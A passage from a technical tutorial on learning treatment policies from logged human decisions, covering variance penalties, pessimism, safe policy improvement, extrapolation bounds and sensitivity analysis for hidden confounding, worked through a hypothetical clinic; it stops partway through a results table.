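V̂_clip is the IPS estimate with clipped weights, V̂ar is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They derived this objective from a lower bound on a policy's value that, with high probability, holds for every policy in the class at once. The objective leaves out further terms in the bound, which grow with the size of the class.

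The penalty can change which policy is chosen for the clinic that treats 2% of its severe patients. The table uses plain IPS and λ = 2.

| Policy | Estimated value | Standard error | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only severe patients | 0.72 | 0.110 | 0.50 |
| Treat everybody | 0.66 | 0.117 | 0.43 |
| Treat nobody | 0.60 | 0.019 | 0.56 |
| Treat only mild patients | 0.54 | 0.044 | 0.45 |

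The penalised method selects treating nobody, which loses 0.12 in value, because the evidence for the better policy, treating only severe patients, comes from just eight treated severe patients. A more precise estimator reduces this loss. A doubly robust estimate with an accurate outcome model would give penalised values of 0.58 for treating only severe patients and 0.57 for treating nobody, so the analyst would choose correctly.

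Swaminathan and Joachims implemented the objective in an algorithm called POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models). Its policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(x,a)), where φ(x,a) is a list of features of the case and action, and w is a list of weights. POEM adjusts w by gradient descent. The variance penalty is awkward to compute one case at a time, so on each pass through the data POEM replaces it with a simpler upper bound that is a sum over cases.

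POEM was tested on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. On one with 14 possible labels, the policy that produced the log made 5.55 labelling errors per item. A policy trained without the variance penalty made 4.64, POEM made 4.48, and a model trained on all the correct labels made 2.82. POEM beat the unpenalised method on every dataset, but on three of the four, most of its improvement over the logging policy came from learning from the logged outcomes rather than from the penalty.

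Another experiment varied the quality of the logging policy by training it on more or less of the data. Better logging policies were harder to beat, but POEM consistently found a policy at least as good. Even logs from poor policies were good enough to learn a better one. This early result showed that a learner can outperform the source of its data, although the source here was a trained model whose action probabilities were recorded, not a person.

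The general principle of choosing by a lower bound is called pessimism. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, explain what it achieves. Suppose R(π) is large enough that, with high probability, |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ R(π) for every policy at once. Let π̂ maximise V̂(π) − R(π), and let π* be the best policy. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

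The first and last steps use the error limits, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most 2R(π*), which depends on how well the log covers the best policy but not the others. A method that maximises the estimate itself needs good coverage of every policy, because a badly covered one might have the highest estimate by chance. However, Jin and colleagues assume the propensities are known. When the analyst has to estimate them, existing guarantees need overlap for all actions to control the extra error.

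In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) penalize each policy by subtracting a multiple of its standard error from its estimated value. They set the multiple so that all the resulting lower bounds hold at once with, say, 95% probability. The analyst can therefore report the bound for the chosen policy without correcting for having chosen it. For 20 policies with independent errors, the multiple is 2.80, compared with 1.64 for a single policy fixed in advance.

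Clipping can keep a learner too close to the logging policy. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) describes a log with 100 actions in which the logging policy takes action 50 in 95% of cases and divides the rest equally among the other actions. Action 1 has the highest average reward, 0.10, while action 50 has 0.051. Each rare action has a weight of 1,980, so clipping the weights at 100 shrinks the estimate for action 1 to about 0.005, and the learner picks action 50 instead.

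They suggest dividing by h(a|x)^α instead of h(a|x), with α between 0 and 1. Unlike clipping, this keeps the differences between small propensities and gives an objective that is easier to optimise. But it still favours common actions. In the same example, the smoothed estimate is higher for action 1 than for action 50 only if α is above about 0.91. Raising α reduces the smoothing, which makes the estimate noisy again because 50,000 cases contain only about 25 examples of each rare action.

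### Large neural networks can overfit the human's choices

A policy flexible enough to treat each logged patient individually can get a high IPS estimate just by repeating logged actions. If outcomes are never negative, raising the probability of a logged action never lowers the estimate. Suppose every patient in the clinic had a unique record, but the propensities still depended only on severity. A policy could repeat the doctors' choice for each patient who recovered and do the opposite for everyone else. Its IPS estimate would be (480 + 420 + 120 + 240)/1,000 = 1.26, a recovery rate of 126%.

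Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting in their paper on the self-normalised estimator. Self-normalisation would reduce the estimate to 100%, which is at least possible but no more informative about new patients. The average weight of 1.26 would show that something was wrong.

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) traces a related failure to action-instability, which means that the learned action depends on which action happened to be logged. Suppose a patient would score 0.7 on some scale of health without treatment and 0.6 with it, so withholding treatment is better. A policy that maximises the IPS estimate for this patient withholds treatment if the log contains the untreated outcome, but gives treatment if the log contains the treated outcome.

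A value-based method, which predicts each action's outcome and takes the action with the highest prediction, doesn't have this problem. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.6 for the two actions fit the patient perfectly whichever action was logged. Subtracting a constant between 0.6 and 0.7 from the outcomes also fixes the policy-based method for this patient, because the worse action's outcome becomes negative. But other patients may need different constants, and finding them is generally as hard as predicting the outcomes.

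For value-based methods, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 2 √( E[(μ̂(X,A) − μ(X,A))²] / τ )

where the average is over the logged actions and τ is the smallest propensity. Any large network that predicts outcomes accurately therefore gives a good policy. The guarantee is loose: with a typical error of 0.05 and τ = 0.2, it only limits regret to 0.22. For policy-based methods, they prove that regret can remain even with unlimited data and no noise in the outcomes, although only for a simple model that copies the nearest logged case. They conjecture that the same is true of neural networks.

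Their experiments support the conjecture. They trained networks 20 times on the same 100 cases, each time randomly redrawing the logged actions. The policy-based networks disagreed substantially with one another on new cases, while the value-based ones were much more consistent. In an image classification task, subtracting 0.1 from the rewards instead of −0.1 made the policy-based objective stable and greatly improved its results.

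However, policy-based methods sometimes do better than value-based ones. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (London, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using combinations of decision trees. Optimising the policy directly beat predicting rewards on three of four datasets, though it depended critically on shifting the rewards. A reward model has the same weakness as the direct method, because it fits the logged actions better than the ones the new policy would take. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that policy-based methods may do better when models are small and wrong, or when overlap is poor. The value-based approach is the better candidate for a very large network, and direct optimisation for a simple rule that doctors could apply by hand.

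### What guarantees an improvement on the human?

To show that a policy beats the human, the analyst needs a lower confidence bound on V(π) − V(h) above zero. In the original clinic, treating only severe patients has an estimated gain of 0.072 with a standard error of 0.017. For a policy fixed in advance, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.044. Choosing among four policies requires a larger multiple of the standard error, 2.24 instead of 1.64, which lowers the bound to 0.034, still above zero. The test protects against chance but not against hidden confounders, which could account for the whole gain.

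*CSPI-MT* (Cho et al., 2024) applies this kind of rule to policies that treat everyone above a cut-off, replacing the existing policy only if a new one is better with at least a pre-set probability. It tests several cut-offs because a method that tests only one often has to keep the existing policy even when a safe improvement exists.

The policy with the highest estimated value isn't necessarily the easiest to prove better than the existing one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) works out the trade-off between a policy's expected gain and its z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest z-score changes the existing policy less than the one with the highest estimated value does.

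In the clinic, that policy treats all severe patients but still treats about 13% of mild ones. Its gain is 0.064 with a z-score of 4.7, compared with 0.072 and 4.3 for treating only severe patients. Stopping treatment for those mild patients would add little to the gain, but the change would depend on a few treated patients with large weights. With a smaller log, this difference could determine whether the new policy passes the test.

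An all-or-nothing test can also reject good changes along with doubtful ones. In the clinic that treats 2% of severe patients, treating only severe patients has an estimated gain of 0.13, but the IPS standard error is 0.11. The lower bound on the gain is about −0.05, so the test keeps the doctors' policy for everyone, including mild patients, for whom the log has plenty of evidence.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) offers a more selective method, SPIBB. If an action appears in the log fewer than a minimum number of times for a given kind of case, SPIBB keeps the existing policy's probability of choosing it. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the minimum. With a minimum of 10, the eight treated severe patients are too few, so the clinic would continue to treat 2% of severe patients. It would stop treating mild ones.

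This raises the clinic's value from 0.590 to 0.602, a gain of 0.012 out of a possible 0.13. The method formally guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy is no more than a set margin worse than the old one. That margin shrinks as the minimum number of examples rises. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) presents a less strict version, which improved both safety and average performance in the paper's experiments.

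SPIBB needs the existing policy as an input, which is a problem when doctors have never written theirs down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar guarantees when the policy is estimated from the log. But the estimated policy, like any cloned policy, loses the benefit of the doctors' private information. If there is little evidence about a whole group of patients, the clinic can avoid this loss by letting the doctors decide for those patients.

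## What can be learned where the human almost always chose the same action?

Leaving decisions about a group of patients to the doctors is safe, but if the doctors are wrong about that group, the mistake will continue. To learn about an action the doctors rarely or never take, the analyst needs either an assumption about the missing outcomes or a log in which somebody acted differently.

Suppose the clinic grades severity from 1 to 5 and has 200 patients in each grade. The doctors treat no one in grades 1 and 2, and half the patients in each of grades 3, 4 and 5.

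| Grade | Recovery rate, untreated | Recovery rate, treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | never in the log |
| 2 | 0.60 | never in the log |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Treating everyone in grades 3 to 5 and nobody else has a value of 0.662, compared with 0.586 for the doctors' decisions. It's less clear whether the clinic should also treat grades 1 and 2.

### Narrowing the question or trusting a model

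The simplest response is to consider only policies whose actions the doctors sometimes took. Sachdeva and colleagues proposed this as one remedy for what they call deficient support. Here, this restriction leads to the policy worth 0.662. It needs no new assumptions, but it can never recommend treatment for grades 1 and 2.

The analyst can also narrow the population to the 600 patients in grades 3 to 5. Treating all of them would give a recovery rate of 0.653. That figure is sound for those patients, but it is not an estimate for the whole clinic, and a reader who doesn't know that 400 patients were left out could easily think it is.

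We could also fit a model to the treated patients and extrapolate. A straight line through their recovery rates in grades 3 to 5 predicts about 0.75 for grade 2 and 0.80 for grade 1, which supports treating everybody. A quadratic curve predicts 0.72 for both grades, which supports leaving grade 1 untreated. With 100 treated patients per grade, we can't tell from the log which model is better, and a larger log would only show which one fits grades 3 to 5.

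### Bounding the missing outcomes

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) replaces the model's prediction with a range. It splits a policy's value into a part from actions the human sometimes took and a part from actions the human never took. For a policy that treats everybody in the five-grade clinic, the first part is 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.66 + 0.60) = 0.392, which inverse propensity scoring can estimate.

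If we know only that recovery rates lie between 0 and 1, the 400 patients in grades 1 and 2 contribute between 0 and 0.4 to the value of treating everybody. That value is then between 0.392 and 0.792, a range too wide to be useful.

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar patients have similar average outcomes. Formally, the mean outcome of an action is L-Lipschitz, which means it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two records. If d(x,xⱼ) is the distance between records x and xⱼ, then

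maxⱼ [μ(xⱼ,a) − L d(x,xⱼ)] ≤ μ(x,a) ≤ minⱼ [μ(xⱼ,a) + L d(x,xⱼ)]

where j runs over the records for which the human sometimes took action a.

Let L be 0.08 per grade. Grade 2 is one step from grade 3, so its recovery rate with treatment is between 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62 and 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78. Grade 1 is two steps away, so its rate is between 0.54 and 0.86. Grades 4 and 5 are further away and don't tighten either range. The value of treating everybody is therefore between 0.624 and 0.720, a range less than a quarter as wide as before.

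For grade 2, even the lower limit of 0.62 is above the untreated rate of 0.60, so the clinic should treat those patients. For grade 1, the untreated rate of 0.75 falls inside the range, so the clinic can't tell from these data whether to treat them.

The formula compares each unsupported record only with supported ones. Comparing grade 3 with grade 1 through grade 2 gives the same limits as comparing them directly, and in general an indirect comparison never gives tighter limits. This saves the analyst from solving an optimisation problem with a constraint for every pair of patients, which would take far more computation.

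The conclusions depend on L, and the log gives only a minimum for it. The treated recovery rate drops by 0.06 between grades 4 and 5, so L must be at least 0.06. It could be much larger, because outcomes may change more from one grade to the next among untreated patients. Khan and colleagues suggest working out how large L could be before the conclusion fails, then asking whether a larger value is plausible, rather than committing to one value. Treating grade 2 is right for any L below 0.10. For grade 1, the better choice is unknown at every value of L that fits the log.

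Other assumptions can also put bounds on recovery rates. If the recovery rate with treatment never rises with severity, it is at least 0.70 in grades 1 and 2, whatever L is. That strengthens the case for treating grade 2 but doesn't settle whether to treat grade 1.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had picked articles at random. They kept only the visits consistent with a more selective policy, which never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. From this reduced log, they estimated the value of policies that did show those articles to some of these users, then compared the results with direct estimates from the full log. Extrapolating with a model overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than bounds that assumed nothing about similarity. One of the policies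 was certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5.

These bounds account for not knowing the results of untried actions, but not for sampling error. In another test with 1,000 cases, even the bounds that assumed nothing about similarity missed the true value by more than 0.01 in a quarter of the runs. With 10,000 cases, they missed it in less than 1% of runs. The smoothness bounds also need more data as more facts are recorded about each case. By Khan and colleagues' derived rate, halving the typical error takes about eight times as many cases with one recorded fact and 128 times as many with five. The bounds also become wide when many facts are recorded, because most patients are then far from one another.

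### Keeping the existing decision unless the worst case favours a change

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) use such bounds to choose a policy. They find each candidate policy's worst case, which is the lowest value consistent with both the log and the assumptions, and choose the policy whose worst case is highest. The log shows the existing policy's value directly, so its worst case is its actual value. A policy with a higher worst case is therefore better than the existing one, provided the assumptions hold and the log is large enough that chance variation is negligible.

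In the five-grade clinic, this rule treats grades 2 to 5 but not grade 1. Its value is at least 0.666, slightly more than the 0.662 from treating grades 3 to 5.

To allow for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues widen the bounds with confidence limits that hold for every record at once. With these limits, the five-grade clinic could no longer justify treating grade 2, because the argument for treatment depends on a margin of 0.02 and each treated recovery rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Khan and colleagues found that intervals built this way were 40% to 50% wider than their own. The extra width is a drawback for estimating a value, but a clinic about to change its practice needs some protection against noise.

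Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that helps American judges decide whether to release people after arrest. Part of the tool adds up points for facts such as a current violent offence or earlier convictions, and flags anyone with at least four points as at elevated risk of a new violent crime. People with the same points always get the same flag, so there is no overlap. The data came from 1,891 cases in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment.

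The researchers estimated how showing the assessment affected violent crime at each points total, and limited how much that effect could change from one total to the next. They set separate limits for unflagged and flagged people, each at three times the largest change in that group's data. The limit for unflagged people was tight, at 0.047 per point, but the limit for flagged people was 1.3, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

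The resulting rule flags only people with six points, the highest total in the data, which reduces the number of flags by 95%. The method selects this rule if a violent crime is considered between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag. If the crime is considered worse than that, the method keeps the original threshold of four points.

This is weaker evidence for leniency than the 95% suggests. The data showed only that removing the flags could do limited harm, not that the flags were useless, and the researchers assumed that a flag itself does enough harm to outweigh this. When they instead attached the assumed harm to the judge's decision to require cash bail, they found no change that was safe once they allowed for chance. The existing policy was also a published formula, so they knew what it would do in every case. With doctors, an analyst would first have to establish that they never treat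 certain patients.

### When the best policy is well covered

Actions the human takes very rarely cause a different problem, because the few examples get very large weights. If the doctors in the original clinic, with its 600 mild and 400 severe patients, treated one mild patient in 1,000 and half of the severe ones, about a third of the logs would include at least one treated mild patient who recovered. Each such patient would have a weight of 1,000 and add 1.0 to the estimated value of treating everybody. Just one would raise the estimate to 1.24, well above the 0.72 for treating only severe patients, and a learner that relied on it would choose the wrong policy.

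Pessimism prevents this mistake by penalising policies with uncertain estimates. One component of the penalty that Jin and colleagues use is

(1/n) √(Σᵢ 1/h(π(Xᵢ)|Xᵢ))

where π(Xᵢ) is the action the policy takes for patient i. It comes to 0.78 for treating everybody and 0.04 for treating only severe patients. Subtracting it leaves 0.46 and 0.68, so the learner makes the right choice. The component depends on the propensities and not on the outcomes, so it stays large even if the log happens to contain no treated mild patients. A penalty based only on the spread of the logged outcomes would miss the danger in that case.

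Let C* be the smallest propensity of any action the best policy takes. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most a constant times

√(d log(nK²) / (C* n))

where K is the number of actions and d measures the complexity of the policy class (for two actions, it is the VC dimension). In this clinic C* is 0.5, because the best policy leaves mild patients untreated, as the doctors nearly always do, and treats severe ones. Guarantees for learners without a penalty depend on the smallest propensity of any action, which is 0.001. Leaving logarithms aside, they are about 22 times weaker.

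The same paper gives a lower limit of 0.12 √(d/(C* n)), so no method can do much better in the worst case. Even if the log covers the best policy poorly, the penalised learner does nearly as well as any policy the log covers well.

However, the theorem's constants are large. With the penalty it requires, the upper bound on regret for 1,000 patients is about 5, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1. Jin and colleagues therefore choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation in practice.

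In their simulations with five actions, a learner without a penalty often missed the best action even when that action made up 90% of the log, because a rarely tried alternative had looked good by luck. The penalised learner usually avoided this mistake. When the log contained the best action 10% of the time and the second best 80%, both learners tended to miss the best action, but the penalised learner settled on the second best. It also did better on many of 33 real datasets. A program had collected these datasets and recorded its propensities.

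For a log of human decisions, C* is large when the human often takes the best action. If the doctors almost always make the same mistake, the best action is rare and C* is tiny, so the guarantee is weakest where correcting them would help most.

### Pooling doctors with different habits

One doctor may always make a mistake that a colleague often avoids. Suppose Dr A and Dr B each see 300 of the clinic's mild patients. Dr A treats none of them and Dr B treats 40%. Dr A's log alone contains no treated mild patients, but the two logs together contain 120.

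He, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, study how to combine such logs. The naive estimator divides by the propensity of whoever made the decision. A second version does the same but gives more influence to decision-makers whose weighted outcomes vary less. The balanced estimator, from earlier work that they cite, divides by the average propensity instead:

h̄(a|x) = Σⱼ nⱼ(x) hⱼ(a|x) / Σⱼ nⱼ(x)

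Here hⱼ is doctor j's policy and nⱼ(x) is the number of patients with record x whom doctor j saw. In the clinic, this equals 0.2, the value an analyst would get by ignoring who made each decision.

The table compares how well the three estimators recover the true recovery rate if all mild patients were treated, which is 0.70. In the middle column, Dr A treats 4% of these patients and Dr B treats 36%, and all three estimators are correct on average.

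| Estimator | Standard error if Dr A treats 4% | Estimate if Dr A treats nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Weighted by variance | 0.07 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The naive estimator needs each doctor to take the action sometimes. When Dr A never does, all of Dr A's patients count as zero and the estimate halves. The variance-weighted version fails completely, because Dr A's zeros have no variance and so get all the weight. The balanced estimator needs only one of the doctors to take the action.

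He and colleagues assume that every decision-maker sees the same mix of cases. That was reasonable for the parallel versions of an online system they studied, but doctors often see different mixes of patients. If the log records the difference, the balanced estimator can account for it, because nⱼ(x) counts each kind of patient separately. Unrecorded differences are a more serious problem. Suppose Dr B's mild patients are frailer than Dr A's, and treatment has no effect on anyone.

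| Mild patients | Untreated: recovered | Treated: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A (300) | 258 of 300 (0.86) | none treated |
| Dr B (300) | 126 of 180 (0.70) | 84 of 120 (0.70) |
| Both (600) | 384 of 480 (0.80) | 84 of 120 (0.70) |

The bottom row matches the original clinic's figures for mild patients, where treatment seemed to lower the recovery rate by ten percentage points. In this example, the whole gap comes from which doctor saw which patients. Recording the doctor's name would correct the comparison among Dr B's patients, but would leave no treated patients to compare with Dr A's untreated ones.

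If the two doctors had similar caseloads, their untreated patients should recover at similar rates. But the rates are 0.86 and 0.70, a gap of about four standard errors. Such gaps are unlikely when a rota assigns patients without regard to their condition. Researchers compare lenient and strict judges for the same reason.

### When almost no action repeats

Doctors also write to their patients and rarely send exactly the same message twice, so each message has a propensity close to zero. A new policy would mostly send messages that nobody has ever sent. Estimates also get noisier when actions come from a fixed but long list. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, found that the variance of inverse propensity scoring grew more than 300-fold when they increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000.

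Their solution is to describe each action by an embedding, E, which is a set of features such as a film's genre or a message's tone. They then compute weights for the features instead of the actions:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(Xᵢ,Eᵢ) Yᵢ, where w(x,e) = p(e|x,π) / p(e|x,h)

The weight on features e is the probability that the new policy's action has those features, divided by the same probability for the human. In one of the paper's examples, the logging policy never takes one of the new policy's actions, and another action has a weight of 4. But all the features those actions can have appear in the log, and the largest feature weight is 1.5.

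The estimator is unbiased if the human's actions cover the features the new policy would produce, and if the action affects the outcome only through those features. The second condition, which Saito and Joachims call "no direct effect", is a strong assumption for written text.

Suppose 80% of the doctors' messages that give a concrete next step are warm and 20% are curt. Patients follow the advice 70% of the time after a warm message and 40% after a curt one. A new policy would always send a curt message with a next step. If the embedding records only whether a message gives a next step, the estimated rate at which patients follow the new policy's advice is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64, but the true rate is 0.40.

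Saito and Joachims derive a formula for this bias:

E[Σ_{a<b} h(a|x,e) h(b|x,e) (μ(x,a,e) − μ(x,b,e)) (w(x,b) − w(x,a))]

The sum runs over pairs of actions with the same features. For the warm and curt messages, it gives 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 20 = 0.24, which matches the error above. The bias disappears if the features identify the action, if messages with the same features work equally well, or if the new policy chooses among those messages in the same proportions as the human did.

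Adding tone to the embedding would remove the bias, but it would raise the weight on the new policy's messages from 4 to 20. Saito and Joachims therefore recommend sometimes leaving out features that matter only a little, accepting some bias to greatly reduce variance. When nobody has supplied useful features, *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes learning them from the log.

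Estimating how well a set of features works still doesn't produce a message to send. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PolicyLift. It first sorts the logged texts into a small number of codes, chosen to predict the outcome and to be common across different kinds of cases. It then learns which code works best in each case, considering only codes that the old system uses often enough. To produce a text, it samples from the old system until a text with the chosen code appears.

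With the sampling step, the method doesn't need the "no direct effect" assumption. If the chosen code is "gives a next step", the method sends warm and curt messages in the same proportions as the doctors did, so the estimate of 0.64 is correct for the messages patients receive. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the value of the policy over codes then equals the value of the policy in use, as long as sampling continues until it finds a match. A code with a propensity of 0.25 takes four drafts on average. However, the method can't learn to prefer warm messages unless tone is part of the code.

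On a benchmark of texts personalised to film viewers, PolicyLift raised the average outcome from 0.103 to 0.236. A method that also used the prompts behind the texts reached 0.227, and another reached 0.268 but varied much more between runs. Sorting the texts into random codes raised the average by only 0.012, compared with 0.133 for learned codes. On a headline-writing task, though, the gains were 0.040 with random codes and 0.048 with learned codes, a difference within the margin of error.

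Language models wrote the texts in both tests, and simulators supplied the outcomes. A log of doctors' messages would be harder to use, because PolicyLift needs the old system to produce new drafts on demand, and few doctors would write four replies when the clinic would send only one. A language model trained to imitate the doctors could write the drafts instead. But if it wrote warm and curt messages in different proportions than the doctors did, the value of 0.64 would no longer apply.

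## What if the human knew something the log does not record?

Suppose again that the clinic's doctors can see severity but the log omits it. An analyst who assumes unconfoundedness will take the raw recovery rates, 0.638 with treatment and 0.653 without, as the rates that would result from treating everybody and treating nobody.

| Policy | Estimate from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.653 | 0.600 |
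| The doctors' own policy | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Treat everybody | 0.638 | 0.660 |

The estimates rank the three policies in the reverse of their true order. A standard learner therefore selects "treat nobody", which is estimated to improve the recovery rate slightly but actually lowers it by almost five percentage points.

A larger log makes this problem worse. With 1,000 patients, the estimated gain from treating nobody is 0.005 with a standard error of 0.010, so a learner that changes policy only when the lower confidence bound on the gain is above zero would keep the doctors' policy. With a million patients, the standard error is 0.0003, and the same learner would switch to the harmful policy of treating nobody.

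### Limiting the influence of the hidden fact

If we put no limit on how much hidden facts could affect the doctors' choices, we could learn very little from the log. The value of treating everybody could be anywhere from 0.204, if none of the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, to 0.884, if all of them would have.

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, narrows this range by limiting how strongly the hidden fact U can affect the choice. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The model assumes that for some number Γ ≥ 1,

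1/Γ ≤ [h(a|x,u) / (1 − h(a|x,u))] / [h(a|x) / (1 − h(a|x))] ≤ Γ

The numerator is the true odds of the action, given everything the human saw. The denominator is the odds an analyst can estimate from the log. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding.

In the clinic, the estimated odds of treatment are 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, but the true odds are 0.25 for mild patients and 1 for severe ones. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 2.125 for severe patients and too high by a factor of 1.88 for mild ones. The model holds with Γ = 2.125, although the analyst could not work this out without knowing severity.

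The limit on the odds also limits the weights. The true weight of a patient who received action a is W = 1/h(a|x,u), and W − 1 is one divided by the odds. If W̃ = 1/h(a|x) is the estimated weight, then

1 + (W̃ − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(W̃ − 1)

With Γ = 2.125, each treated patient's weight must lie between 2 and 5.52, and each untreated patient's between 1.22 and 2. The treated patients' weights must also sum to 1,000, because those 320 patients together represent all 1,000.

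In the worst case for treating everybody, the 204 treated patients who recovered get the lowest possible weight and represent 408 patients. The 116 who did not recover must then represent the other 592, so each gets a weight of 5.10, which is within the limit. The value is therefore at least 0.408. In the best case, those 116 get the lowest weight and represent 232 patients, so the value is at most 0.768. The same steps give a range for treating nobody.

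| Policy | Worst case | Best case | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.600 |
| The doctors' own policy | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Treat everybody | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.660 |

The doctors' value has no range because the log shows it directly. A cautious learner that chooses the policy with the best worst case keeps the doctors' policy. It gives up the gain of 0.012 from treating everybody but avoids the loss of 0.048 from treating nobody.

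The ranges are wide because the model limits how much the hidden fact affects treatment, but not how much it affects recovery. In the worst case, the hidden fact separates patients who would recover from those who wouldn't. Real severity is a much weaker predictor, since it lowers the recovery rate with treatment only from 0.70 to 0.60.

### Improving on a baseline

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) turns this model into a method for learning policies. The analyst names a baseline policy π₀, such as the current standard of care. For each candidate policy, the method finds the smallest gain over π₀ that any weights within the limits could produce. It then chooses the policy for which this smallest gain is largest.

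The worst weights are easy to find for a fixed policy. Within each treatment group, the method sorts patients by how much they contribute to the gain, then gives those below a cut-off the highest allowed weight and the rest the lowest. To search over policies, the method alternates between finding these weights and adjusting the policy slightly to do better under them.

If the baseline is one of the candidates, the chosen policy's estimated worst-case gain can't be negative, because keeping the baseline gains zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the true gain is at least this estimate minus an error that shrinks as 1/√n. This holds only if Γ is large enough to cover the actual confounding and every action's true propensity is above some fixed minimum. A larger log shrinks the sampling error but doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to the hidden fact.

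When there may be hidden confounding, the policy the method chooses can depend on the baseline. Without hidden confounding, changing the baseline adds the same constant to every policy's gain, so the best policy stays the same. But in the clinic with Γ = 2.125, the average effect of treatment could be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.23. The method therefore treats nobody if that is the baseline, because treatment might be harmful, and treats everybody if that is the baseline, because stopping might be harmful.

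Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, a well-known case in which an observational study was misleading. In the Women's Health Initiative's observational study, women taking hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In its parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because heart disease was dangerously common among the women assigned to it. One popular explanation is that women who chose hormones also exercised more and ate better, which the data did not record.

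The test used data from 48,458 women in the observational study to learn policies and data from 13,594 women in the trial to evaluate them. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus a made-up bonus for treatment, to represent relief from menopausal symptoms. The table shows results relative to treating nobody, with the bonus set at 0.93 points.

| Γ used in training | Improvement in the trial (points) |
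|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.24 |
| 1.11 | −0.25 |
| 1.15 | +0.21 |
| 1.20 | +0.47 |
| 1.25 | +0.13 |
| 1.35 | −0.08 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |

With Γ close to 1, the learned policy did harm, as did two standard methods that assumed unconfoundedness. With moderate values of Γ, the learned policy was an improvement, and with very large values it treated nobody. When the bonus was small, treating nobody was probably best and there was little to gain. The standard method did better when the bonus was large, because it treated more women.

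This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The bonus was invented, and only a narrow range of Γ led to a gain. If blood pressure has a typical standard deviation of about 17 points, the difference between the two halves of a trial this size has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so chance could explain much of the pattern. One robust policy, learned with a bonus of 1.43 points and Γ = 1.28, did 0.51 points worse than treating nobody. The guarantee covers women like those in the observational study, and the trial's participants may have been different.

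### Sharper bounds and a simpler rule

Kallus and Zhou's worst case is more pessimistic than the assumptions require. Their method lets the weights add up to the wrong number of patients and corrects for this by dividing by the total. In the clinic without severity, this would lower the worst case for treating everybody from 0.41 to 0.39. When the log records several kinds of patient, the weights can also represent the wrong mix of them, even though the log shows the right one.

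Two newer papers use the sharp bound, which is the tightest one the assumptions allow: Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, and Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. For each record and action, let q be the outcome that separates the worst 1/(1+Γ) of logged outcomes from the rest. The lowest possible mean outcome is

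μ₋(x,a) = h(a|x) E[wY | X = x, A = a]

where w is the highest allowed weight for outcomes below q and the lowest allowed weight for outcomes above it. Cutting at this point makes the weights for each kind of patient add up to the right number. With Γ = 2.125, the worst 32% of treated patients' outcomes get a weight of 5.52 and the rest get 2, which gives 0.408 again. (Where outcomes tie at q, as they do with recovery scored 0 or 1, the cut divides the tied patients.)

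This formula removes the need to search for the worst weights. Both papers add corrections like those in the doubly robust estimator, so small errors in the fitted models have little effect on the bound. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee requires the error in the propensities to shrink as fast as 1/√n, which flexible machine-learning models usually can't achieve. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires errors to shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4).

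Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with increasingly strong hidden confounding. The table gives the improvement over choosing treatments at random.

| Method | True Γ = 2 | True Γ = 4 | True Γ = 8 | True Γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Doubly robust | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
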